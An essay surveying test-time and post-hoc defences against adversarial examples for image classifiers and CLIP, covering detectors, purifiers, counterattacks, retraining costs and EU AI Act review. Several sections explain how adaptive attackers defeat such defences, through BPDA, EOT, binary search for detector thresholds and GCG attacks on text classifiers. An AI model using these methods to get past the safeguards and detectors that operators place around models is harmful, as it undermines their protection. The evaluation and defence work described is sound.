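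Test-time prompt tuning differs little from some training-free defences. TTC, which the survey calls training-free, adds a counter-perturbation to the image to undo the attack. Both methods optimise values for each input, and they differ mainly in whether those values belong to the prompt or the image. Whether the changes last matters more to an operator. If the system discards the tuned prompt after each input, the next user gets the model that the operator tested. But if changes build up, the deployed model drifts from the tested one, and an attacker might be able to steer it with a series of inputs. A method that changes the base model's weights is not post-hoc in the sense used here, even if it needs very little data.

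The survey's experiments seem to favour the training-free group. On photographs of pets, a PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255 cut plain CLIP's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0%. Under attack, the best of three adversarially fine-tuned models reached 41.2%, while COLA, a training-free method that moves the image's embedding closer to those of the captions, reached 77.2%. COLA also had much better clean accuracy (87.9% against 65.9%). However, Fu and Zhang don't state whether the attacker knew about the defences. If the attack was computed on plain CLIP, the comparison would be unfair, because the attack would exploit weaknesses that the fine-tuned models largely share with plain CLIP but would not account for COLA. Fu and Zhang also didn't test any adaptation methods.

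### DAD, a "data-free" defence that trains a detector

*DAD* (Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty, 2022), short for "data-free adversarial defense", is designed for cases where someone has a trained classifier but not its training data, for instance because the data consists of private biometric records. A detector flags images that look attacked, and a correction step filters them before they go to the base model.

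They build the detector in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on an unrelated collection of photographs.
2. Attack this classifier with PGD to get attacked versions of the photographs.
3. Train a small network to tell clean images from attacked ones by the logits they produce.
4. Attach this detector to the frozen base model and train it further on a mixture of clean and attacked test images, without labels.

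"Data-free" therefore means only that the defence does not need the base model's training data. It still needs other images, a training run, and examples of attacks on the base model. Nayak and colleagues also acknowledge that DAD is not strictly a black-box defence, because its detector uses logits.

In the last step, the detector has no labels and could learn to call every image clean, so the training rewards it for splitting the mixture about evenly between clean and attacked. Real traffic is unlikely to be half attacks. The later DAD++ paper tested uneven mixtures on photographs of birds. With two clean images for every attacked one, clean accuracy fell from 74.0% to 67.4% in one test. With the ratio reversed, it fell only from 72.2% to 71.6%. Both mixtures contain far more attacks than the traffic of a service where one input in a thousand is an attack.

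The correction step needs no training. It uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). Adversarial perturbations often sit in the fine detail, so DAD keeps only frequencies within some radius r. A small radius removes more of the attack but also more of the picture. DAD picks the radius for each image by trying 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16, and computing two scores at each:

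- how similar the filtered image is to the unfiltered one, from 0 to 1
- how often, in ten slightly randomised runs of the base model, the filtered image still gets the same label as the attacked image.

DAD increases the radius as long as the similarity is higher than the share of repeated labels. For example, if the similarity at radius 8 is 0.7 and four runs out of ten repeat the label, DAD tries radius 10, because 0.7 is more than 0.4. There the similarity is 0.8, but nine runs out of ten repeat the label, which suggests that the attack is getting through again. DAD therefore stops and uses radius 8.

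On CIFAR-10, an undefended network had 93.07% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of white-box attacks plus Square Attack, with a budget of 8/255. DAD raised robust accuracy to 37.37% and lowered clean accuracy only to 93.05%. That small loss is a best case, since clean accuracy fell to 89.01% when the mixture used to adapt the detector contained PGD attacks instead.

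All these attacks targeted the base model alone, so the figures apply to an attacker who does not know DAD is there. Nayak and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. An obvious one would put the perturbation in the low frequencies that the filter keeps, and I would not expect the 37% figure to hold against it.

DAD++ uses the detector's output to limit how much the correction step filters an image. The correction step searches for a radius at which the label changes, which is useful for an attacked image but tends to produce a wrong label for a clean one flagged by mistake. DAD++ therefore sets a minimum radius equal to the image's width times the detector's estimated probability that the image is clean. For an image 32 pixels wide, a probability of 90% gives a minimum radius of about 29, which filters out very little, while 10% gives about 3. On the bird photographs under PGD, this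 raised clean accuracy from 63.1% to 71.0% and lowered robust accuracy from 30.6% to 28.9%.

### IG-Defense: keeping the neurons that matter

IG-Defense works inside the network. Kulkarni and Weng looked at how attacks change the activity of individual neurons, the units that make up each layer. In five networks, successful attacks reduced the activity of neurons important to the correct class by 33% on average, and raised the activity of those important to the wrong class by about as much. A defence that blocked this shift might make the attack fail.

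The defence first ranks the neurons in a late layer by their importance to each class. The leave-one-out method switches off one neuron at a time and measures how far the class's logit drops. This takes 28 minutes for 512 neurons but is needed only once per model. A faster method uses CLIP to match neurons to class names in two minutes, but gives slightly lower clean accuracy. The network then runs twice on each incoming image. The first run produces a provisional label, and the second keeps only the neurons most important to that label, such as 50 out of 512.

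If the attack has already made the provisional label from the first run wrong, the second run keeps the wrong neurons. Kulkarni and Weng therefore add a little random noise to the image in the first run, which can be enough to disrupt a finely tuned perturbation.

They also tested the defence against attacks aimed at this weakness. An image counts as correctly classified only if it is classified correctly under all nine attacks in a set. Three target the defended model, and six are computed on the base model and then transferred. The results below are for one CIFAR-10 network with the leave-one-out ranking.

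| Defence | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, all nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| Noise only | 56.19% | 56.14% |
| Masking only | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| Masking and noise | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Masking gains 2.4 points against AutoAttack alone, but nothing against the full set of nine attacks. Masking with added noise still gains 1.8 points against the full set. The average gain of 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 in the paper's abstract was measured with AutoAttack, and the gains against all nine attacks are smaller. They are still better than those of three earlier test-time defences in the same comparison, which ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.5. IG-Defense doubles the running time, whereas one of the earlier defences multiplies it by 46.

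### The latent ensemble: averaging shifted copies

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, also change what happens between layers, but they need no data to prepare the defence. They make copies of the image and shift each by a few whole pixels. Every copy goes through the first part of the network, which produces a map of features. The defence shifts each map back so that they all line up, takes the average, and passes it to the rest of the network:

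average features = (1/N) × the sum of Aᵢ(φ(gᵢ(x))) over all N shifts

Here gᵢ shifts the image, φ is the first part of the network, and Aᵢ undoes the shift on the feature map. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, there are 7 × 7 = 49 copies. The method is named after stochastic resonance, a technique first applied to climate dynamics and later to signal processing. Adding noise to several copies of a faint signal and combining them can reveal detail that the instrument would otherwise miss.

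The method relies on the attack being tuned to one exact arrangement of pixels. Networks often summarise an image on a coarse grid, and a shift of one pixel changes how the image falls on that grid. The image's real content produces similar features in each shifted copy, while the errors caused by the attack vary and partly cancel when averaged. If the errors in the 49 copies were unrelated, averaging would shrink their typical size to one seventh (1/√49).

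In practice, the errors are partly correlated, and Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer. Averaging 49 errors of equal size with correlation ρ shrinks the typical error to √((1 + 48ρ)/49) of its original size, which is about a third at ρ = 0.09 and nearly two thirds at ρ = 0.41. The errors therefore cancel much less than they would if they were uncorrelated.

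They tested the method on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Under PGD with 100 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, it raised accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. When they gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, with every shift and the gradients through all the copies, accuracy fell to 52.4%, which removed about a third of the gain. They report no AutoAttack result for this better-informed attacker.

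Lao and colleagues also count the extra memory and time an attacker needs as an advantage. In one test, attacking a single image through all the copies took 10.6 GB of memory, which they say makes such attacks impractical on standard hardware. This seems too optimistic, since many consumer graphics cards have 12 GB or more. Their attack on CIFAR-10 took eight times as long, which would slow an attacker but hardly stop one who needs only one image to work.

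The largest gain is on a network without adversarial training, where accuracy under PGD rose from 0.03% to 65.4%, but Lao and colleagues give no accuracy figure for that network against an attacker who knows the shifts. Kulkarni and Weng tested IG-Defense only on adversarially trained networks. The evidence that these two defences help against an informed attacker therefore comes from adversarially trained models, and an operator with an ordinary model cannot infer from it how much protection to expect.

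## Why do operators want a defence that needs no retraining?

Many operators want to protect a model without adversarial training, which takes computation, reduces accuracy and requires access to weights they may not have. A wrapper also has drawbacks, some of which recur with every query.

### What adversarial training costs

RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models in the ranking with ordinary models to measure how much clean accuracy they had lost. The table shows the leading entries on three image collections. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

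| Collection and L-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average clean accuracy lost, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

The last column covers only models for which Bunzel found the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture. For the others, Bunzel used a related architecture, but seems to have made an error on CIFAR-100. The gap stated for the top model there implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure the paper gives for the substitute architecture on the much easier CIFAR-10.

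Lost accuracy harms an operator even if nobody attacks the model. At a million ordinary images a day, a loss of 8.5 points means 85,000 more daily mistakes. The true loss on ImageNet may be larger, because many of Bunzel's ordinary models used an older training recipe. As of July 2026, the newest entry in the ranking was also from 2024.

The leading CIFAR-10 entry builds on a network from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They ran ten PGD steps before each weight update, so each update took about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training. The network became moderately robust on pictures 32 pixels wide, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and training it took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. That is at least a fortieth of the computation used to train Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama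 language model, which a standard formula puts at about 4 × 10^22 operations.

Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much computation goes into training. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Part of the remaining gap comes from a flaw in the test. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 viewed the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network, and the team judged 727 invalid because the viewers could not reliably recognise the original object. An attack with a budget of 8/255 is supposed to leave the true label intact, but against a robust network it sometimes changes what the picture shows.

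The final step to 75.28% came from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), a post-hoc defence that freezes the trained weights and adds a small operation before each activation function, the step where a layer transforms its values. One pass over the training data gives the mean and standard deviation of each channel, a group of related values. When the network is in use, the operation replaces any value within a threshold of its channel's mean with that mean and leaves other values unchanged. If the mean is 2 and the threshold is 0.1, then 2.07 becomes 2 but 2.3 stays 2.3. Amini and colleagues argue that such small variations carry little information about the image but leave room for an attack.

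This add-on gained 1.57 points with almost no overhead, but it also makes the gradient zero close to the mean, which can make gradient-based attacks look weaker than they are. AutoAttack covers part of that risk because it includes one attack that needs no gradients.

Few operators need a record result, and hardening an existing model can be much cheaper. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports hardening a smaller version of CLIP in about 10 hours on a single A100, a data-centre processor. A larger version took six days on four A100s, or 576 processor-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per processor-hour, the two runs would cost about $20 and $1,150. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hardened a vision-language model with 20 billion parameters on one machine with four processors.

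Some of these savings come from using a weaker attack during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* used two PGD steps per update. *Generalist++* (2025) went from ten steps to three for ImageNet, and describes adversarial training on large data sets as still limited by cost. Weaker training attacks may leave a model less robust, as Mądry and colleagues found with FGSM. Still, for an operator who has the weights, the computing cost is often a poor reason to avoid adversarial training, and the loss of accuracy is a better one.

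### Protection against the wrong attack

Adversarial training can also fail against attacks that differ from those used in training. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who could change up to 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, each by any amount. One network trained against L-infinity attacks fell to as low as 7.4% accuracy, while a network trained against attacks on few pixels kept at least 31.9%.

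Language models show the same pattern. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) trained text classifiers of several sizes to resist GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model fail. The target was a GCG success rate of 10% or less, with a loss of no more than two points of clean accuracy. All 16 spam classifiers trained on GCG attacks met the target, but no classifier of any size met it when trained on a weaker attack called RandomToken.

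Latent adversarial training, which takes less compute, perturbs the values inside a language model instead of searching for harmful text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tested it on a task with very short inputs, where the attacker's added text was nearly as long as the input. GCG still succeeded 88% of the time against the standard version and 52% against the paper's own version. Training directly on text generated by GCG worked best.

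These results count against adversarial training only if post-hoc defences generalise better, and a post-hoc defence can be just as narrow. DAD's frequency filter, for instance, relies on the attack being in an image's fine detail. But an operator using post-hoc defences who discovers a new kind of attack can add another filter without a new training run.

### Missing weights and missing data

A firm that uses someone else's model through an API, an interface for sending inputs and receiving outputs, usually cannot retrain it. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) calls adversarial training "often impractical when data or model access is limited". Such a firm can only add a post-hoc defence, change supplier or go without a defence.

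Many post-hoc defences, including IG-Defense, the latent ensemble and DAD, also need access to the model that an API may not give. The firm can still filter inputs, check outputs and restrict what the surrounding software may do. But the supplier can replace the model at any time, and a filter tuned to one version's weaknesses might protect the next version less well, so the firm has to repeat its tests after each change.

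An operator may also have a model but not its training data. Besides privacy, Nayak and colleagues list ownership and the difficulty of transferring large data sets as possible reasons. Their examples include Facebook's face recognition model DeepFace and models trained on JFT-300M, a private Google image collection. The operator could generate artificial training images from the model itself, but Nayak and colleagues think this takes too much computation, especially since adversarial training would add more.

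They understate a simpler option, which is to use other data. OpenAI never released the images it trained CLIP on, but *Quality Text, Robust Vision* hardened CLIP with ImageNet. This works when a public collection resembles the model's inputs, which is more likely for photographs of everyday objects than for hospital scans or fingerprints. Retraining is therefore harder without the original data, but it is normally impossible without the model's weights.

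### Speed, reversal and separate tuning

Hardening the larger CLIP takes six days, and the operator then has to test the new model. New attacks can arrive faster than that, as the run of broken AI agents in July 2026 showed. On the day an attack becomes known, an operator can block a malicious phrase or require human approval for payments. But a filter written in a hurry may stop only the version of the attack that its author has seen, so it is mainly useful for giving the operator time to prepare a better fix.

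An operator who has kept the old weights can undo retraining by loading them again, so easy reversal is a weaker argument for a wrapper than it sounds. A wrapper does have an advantage before it goes live, because a detector can first run on real traffic and record what it would have blocked without blocking anything. This shows the operator how many ordinary users it would have affected.

A post-hoc defence is useful partly because an operator can tune it separately from the model. For example, with the two masking defences that Yefet et al. tested, an operator could mask every variable name in code from strangers but only suspicious names in code from colleagues. In adversarial training, the balance between robustness and accuracy depends on choices such as the attack budget and the length of training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* varied both to compare the results. Changing the budget requires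 another training run.

Operators can also combine the two approaches. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest clean accuracy of the 98 CIFAR-10 models with an L-infinity budget in Bunzel's comparison. Its clean accuracy is only 4.27 points below that of the best ordinary model. Somebody still has to train the robust classifier, but the operator can adjust the mixture afterwards.

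### Does a wrapper escape regulatory review?

In regulated fields, a changed system may have to repeat its safety assessment, so leaving the model untouched looks attractive. The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or works as a medical device. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, including measures against adversarial examples.

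The duty does not apply yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the original deadline was 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education and law enforcement. After a postponement, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* lists 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices. Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy and leaves the Commission to encourage suitable benchmarks. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those used in machine-learning research.

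After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system already on the market needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the AI Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

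This definition does not depend on whether the weights change, so a wrapper is not automatically exempt. CERRE suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks. Its own list includes fine-tuning, reconfigured input and output filters, replaced guardrails and new safety thresholds. The European Commission's *Recital 128* cites a change of "software architecture" as one that may affect compliance. Putting a new purifier in front of a classifier could plausibly be such a change.

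There are also arguments for treating a wrapper as routine maintenance. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines substantial modification similarly, and according to CERRE, the test in draft guidance on the Act is whether a software update brings new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. A filter that only makes attacks harder would not be a substantial modification by that test, but one that also rejects legitimate job applications would be more likely to count as one, particularly if it rejects one group of applicants more often than another.

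Even when a change is substantial, the provider need not repeat every test. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, under which tests remain valid for aspects that the change does not affect. This could favour some wrappers over retraining. If a detector passes 99% of inputs to the old model untouched, most of the earlier test results still apply. A wrapper that blurs every image lacks this advantage because, like retraining, it can change any answer. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and that statement would be out of date if a wrapper lowered clean accuracy.

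The burden of a new assessment also varies. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of recruitment or education software carry out the assessment themselves, while biometric systems may need an outside body and medical devices follow the procedure in their own legislation. The Commission notes that the displayed text does not yet include the changes a 2026 amendment made to this article. A hospital that makes a substantial modification itself becomes the legal provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

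In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's surgical risk, and a second system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. An update to the first system can make the second perform worse, even though the second has not changed. Adding a wrapper to the first system could have the same effect. For example, Fu and colleagues propose a defence that alters a classifier's confidence scores to confuse attackers but keeps its labels. This is harmless if a person reads only the label, but not if another system relies on the score.

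Planning ahead is the most reliable way to avoid repeated reviews. The AI Act's definition covers only unforeseen changes, so a provider can describe future filter updates, and the limits on them, in the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical AI, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer specifies which changes it intends to make and how it will test them, and changes that follow the authorised plan need no new marketing submission. Such a plan can cover retraining as well as wrappers, which removes much of the regulatory advantage of leaving the weights unchanged.

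### When running costs exceed the price of retraining

Adversarial training is mostly a one-off cost, while a wrapper may add computation to every query. Let T be the cost of retraining, measured in ordinary queries to the model, and let k be the factor by which the defence multiplies the cost of a query. After n queries, the retrained model has cost T + n and the defended one has cost kn. The two are equal when

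n = T / (k − 1)

and from then on the wrapper is the more expensive choice. If T is a billion queries and the defence doubles the cost of each query, as IG-Defense roughly does, the break-even point is a billion queries. At a million queries a day, that takes two years and nine months. Some test-time defences are far slower. At k = 176, the break-even point comes after 5.7 million queries, or less than six days.

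T has to include the search for adversarial examples as well as the weight updates. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) counts the compute for both, and both grew from round to round in its experiments. It treats a training step as taking three times the compute of an ordinary query. Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million training images, and each of their training steps took about nine times the compute of an ordinary one. This puts T at roughly 500 million × 3 × 9, or 13.5 billion queries. At the other extreme, hardening the small version of CLIP took ten hours on one processor. Assuming that processor can classify 1,000 images a second, T is only 36 million queries.

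| Retraining job | T, in queries | Break-even at k = 2 | Break-even at k = 176 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, hardened in 10 hours | 36 million | 36 million | 0.2 million |
| Round figure used above | 1 billion | 1 billion | 5.7 million |
| Record CIFAR-10 network | 13.5 billion | 13.5 billion | 77 million |

A busy service would pass most of these break-even points quickly, so saving computation is a good reason for a wrapper only when k is close to 1 or traffic is light. Changing the output scores, as Fu and colleagues do, adds almost no computation to a query. With k = 1.01 and T = 1 billion, the break-even point is 100 billion queries. Frequent retraining also favours the wrapper. Retraining four times a year takes 4T of computation, though a wrapper may need updates too.

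The formula compares only computing bills and treats the two defences as equally good. It leaves out the 85,000 extra mistakes a day in the ImageNet example, which could easily cost more than the processors.

An operator can lower k by applying a compute-heavy defence only to suspicious inputs. Suppose a detector adds 5% to the compute for every query and sends 1% of inputs to a correction step that uses as much compute as 100 queries. The average compute per query is then 1 + 0.05 + 0.01 × 100, or 2.05 times that of the undefended model, compared with 101 times if every input were corrected. The saving shrinks as the detector flags more inputs.

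### False alarms

Attacks are rare in most services. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs. Out of a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 normal inputs, so only about 1% of its alarms are right.

Even if the detector caught every attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct, because attacks are so rare. For half of the alarms to be correct, the operator would instead have to reduce false alarms to about one in every 10,500 normal inputs. Tests on equal numbers of clean and attacked images can hide this problem. DAD's detector identified 91.42% of attacked images on CIFAR-10, but an operator cannot judge whether that is useful without knowing the detector's false-alarm rate and how common attacks are.

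The harm a false alarm does depends on how the service handles flagged inputs. If it rejects them, about 10,000 legitimate requests in every million fail. If a person spends one minute on each, reviewing the flagged inputs from a million requests takes about 168 hours and finds 95 attacks. That might be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for holiday photographs. Automatic correction, as in DAD++, is less disruptive, provided it seldom spoils a normal input.

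## How much must the attacker be assumed to know?

A defence can do well in a test simply because the attacker in the test did not know about it. Attackers have roughly three levels of knowledge:

- An unaware attacker attacks the base model and does not know that it has a defence.
- An aware attacker knows which method the defence uses but not its secrets, such as the exact threshold of a detector.
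- A fully informed attacker has the code, the settings and the weights of any helper model. All this attacker lacks are random numbers that the defence has yet to draw.

White-box access to the base model does not imply knowledge of the defence. Someone who downloads a public model can compute gradients through it without knowing about the defensive wrapper an operator puts around it. The two are easy to confuse. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) describes its tests on a public image model as "standard white-box" evaluation, although the attacker in those tests is unaware of the defence.

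### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into the enemy's hands. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Designs leak through staff, stolen machines and published code, and replacing a design takes much longer than changing a key.

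By this standard, a defence for an AI model has to work against an attacker who knows the method. A secret setting can serve as a key only if it is hard to guess, and many are easy to guess. For example, a detector might flag every input that scores above some threshold between 0 and 1. An attacker who can submit inputs with known scores and see which ones are flagged soon finds the threshold by binary search. A label-only attacker finds the point where a label flips in the same way.

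Testing against an attacker who doesn't know about a wrapper can make a worthless one look excellent. In the earlier example of a linear model with 784 pixels, an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers an image's score of 2 by 2.46 and flips the answer. If a wrapper mirrors every image left to right, and the original image still scores 2 when mirrored, each of the attacker's pixel changes lands on the opposite side, where the weight's sign is as likely to work against the attacker as for them. The changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.12.

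Robust accuracy would rise sharply in such a test. But an attacker who knows about the wrapper can mirror the perturbation in advance, which again lowers the score by the full 2.46.

### Obfuscated gradients

Most defences are harder to undo than mirroring an image, so an informed attacker needs gradients through the whole system, including the wrapper. A defence has obfuscated gradients if adversarial examples exist but following the gradients doesn't lead to them. This can happen because a step in the defence has no useful derivative, because the defence is random, or because it runs so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back.

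For example, suppose a wrapper rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, so 0.52 becomes 0.5. Raising the pixel to 0.521 still gives 0.5. Because such small changes don't affect the output, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. But raising the pixel by the full 8/255 takes it to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6, so the wrapper more than triples the attacker's change. A tester relying on PGD might miss this and conclude that the image is safe.

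The standard remedy is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, which computes the answer. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the step that lacks a usable derivative with a simple function that has one, usually the identity, which returns its input unchanged. This works well for rounding because a rounded pixel is close to the original. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that it can work less well for defences with many iterations.

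Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking defences that rely on randomness. If a defence rotates each image by a random angle, a gradient computed for one angle may be useless for the next. The attacker therefore computes the gradient for many random draws and averages them. Averaging 100 samples cuts the noise tenfold, by the same square-root rule as in the latent ensemble. A ten-step PGD attack then needs 1,000 gradient computations instead of ten, but this extra computation is often not enough to deter attackers.

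Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made the problem widely known in 2018, when they broke several published defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In 2020, Tramèr et al. broke defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. The adaptive test reported in a paper can therefore still be too weak.

### Nine test-time defences, measured again

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or other iterative procedure on each input to clean it or to adjust the network. Their attacker knew everything except the state of the random number generator. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control.

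| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Base model alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Purifier with a score-based generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Purifier with a single gradient step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Purifier that also uses other images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
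| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Self-supervised purifier | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

Every reported figure was too high. Four defences (Hedge Defense, SODEF, AID-Purifier and the purifier that uses other images) weakened an already robust base model, and Anti-adversary had no effect. The purifier with a generative model gave the largest real gain, 33.7 points, but it made every query 176 times slower, and the adversarially trained base models in the same table reach 49% to 67% without any added defence.

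Seven of the nine defences use a helper network, so most are not training-free. A few train the helper together with the base model, so they are not post-hoc either. Hedge Defense and Anti-adversary use no helper. One lowered its base model's score by two points and the other did not improve its own, which is a poor record for the training-free approach.

SODEF is an example of how a reported figure can be wrong even when the test looks thorough. It replaces the end of a robust network with a layer that is supposed to pull small disturbances back towards a stable point. Its inventors attacked it directly with AutoAttack, and also with images that AutoAttack had produced against the base model. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no adversarial example. Because the base model was robust, most of the transferred images were clean. AutoAttack also stops once an image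 is misclassified instead of pushing the model further into its mistake, so the adversarial images it does find transfer less well.

Croce and colleagues ran a stronger version of PGD on every image, again on the base model alone, and kept increasing the loss for 100 steps. On 1,000 test images, the model with SODEF had an accuracy of 60.9% under the transferred AutoAttack and 52.2% under the new attack. The base model without SODEF scored 53.9%.

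This attack used no knowledge of SODEF. RayS, which brought Anti-adversary down from 79.2% to 66.6%, also used no knowledge of the defence and needs only the labels the defended system returns. When an attack with less information beats one with more, obfuscated gradients are a likely reason, since an informed attacker could have run the simpler attack too.

Public rankings are little help with such defences. RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness or optimise during use, because its standard attacks can't reliably measure their robustness. Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences a promising line of research, but question whether classifiers that run hundreds of times slower are practical. Re-tests of diffusion purifiers and of defences for language models have since found similar gaps.

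### A counterattack for CLIP

The same question has come up with CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP compares their embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It then divides the similarities by a constant, typically 0.01, and applies softmax to get probabilities. If the "cat" caption scores 0.25 and the "dog" caption 0.22, the difference of 0.03 becomes 3, and "cat" gets a probability of 95%. An attacker can therefore change the answer by moving the similarities only a few hundredths.

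In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) proposed test-time counterattacks (TTC), which use an attack algorithm to undo attacks. They had noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, which they call "false stability". They attribute this to PGD moving the image in the directions to which the embedding responds most strongly, until it reaches a point where random noise has little effect because it barely moves the image in those directions.

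TTC processes an image x in four steps, where f(x) is its embedding:

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 per pixel and compute the relative drift, τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise still on it.
3. Otherwise, start from the noise and take two PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from f(x), while keeping every pixel within 4/255 of its original value.
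4. Take a weighted average of the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, add it to the image and classify the result. With the default settings, the weights are about 2%, 12% and 87%.

For example, if f(x) has length 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, then τ is 0.15 and the counterattack goes ahead. The counterattack needs no label or training. It has no target embedding to aim for, so it pushes the embedding away from where the attacker put it and relies on the right caption being the nearest one afterwards. In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) object that nothing in this procedure steers the embedding towards the correct meaning.

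On 16 image datasets, a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced plain CLIP's average accuracy to 2.7%. TTC raised this to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy only from 61.5% to 59.8%. Random noise alone reached 3.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from the counterattack. The best of three adversarially fine-tuned models scored 28.8% under attack and 42.3% on clean images.

With a budget of 4/255, Xing and colleagues used five counterattack steps instead of two, and robust accuracy rose from 0.1% to 20.6%. Clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points on average, but on ImageNet it fell from 59.7% to 34.0%. The number of steps is also hard to choose because an operator doesn't know the attacker's budget.

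In all these tests, the attacker had the full weights of the deployed model but did not know about TTC. A fine-tuned model has no wrapper, so an attacker with its weights is fully informed. The comparison is therefore uneven, because TTC's 39.2% was measured against a less informed attacker than fine-tuning's 28.8%.

### The successors

Several papers have improved on TTC under the same assumption. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adapts the counterattack noise to each image and reports a gain of 52.4 points over plain CLIP at 1/255, with a loss of 1.1 points on clean images. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) introduces DOC, which searches more directions for a counterattack and gains over 30 points. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) introduces MAC, which uses several views of the image to guide the counterattack.

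Malik, Naseer and Khan found that false stability holds only for weak noise. As the noise gets stronger, the order reverses, and attacked images drift much further than clean ones. This difference is larger than the one under weak noise, so it is easier to detect. Their "drift gate" adds noise of up to 24/255, measures how far the embedding moves, and applies a defence only if the distance exceeds 0.85. Otherwise, plain CLIP classifies the original image. The gate requires one extra run of the image network.

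They tested the gate on eight collections with a larger version of CLIP and a budget of 4/255. TTC with its own threshold had 61.7% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy. Using the drift gate instead raised clean accuracy to 73.2%, close to plain CLIP's 76.1%, and barely changed robust accuracy, at 69.6%. The gate left about 90% of clean images alone. They chose the threshold of 0.85 on the same eight collections, which may inflate these numbers a little, but the gate also helped on ImageNet and four variants of it.

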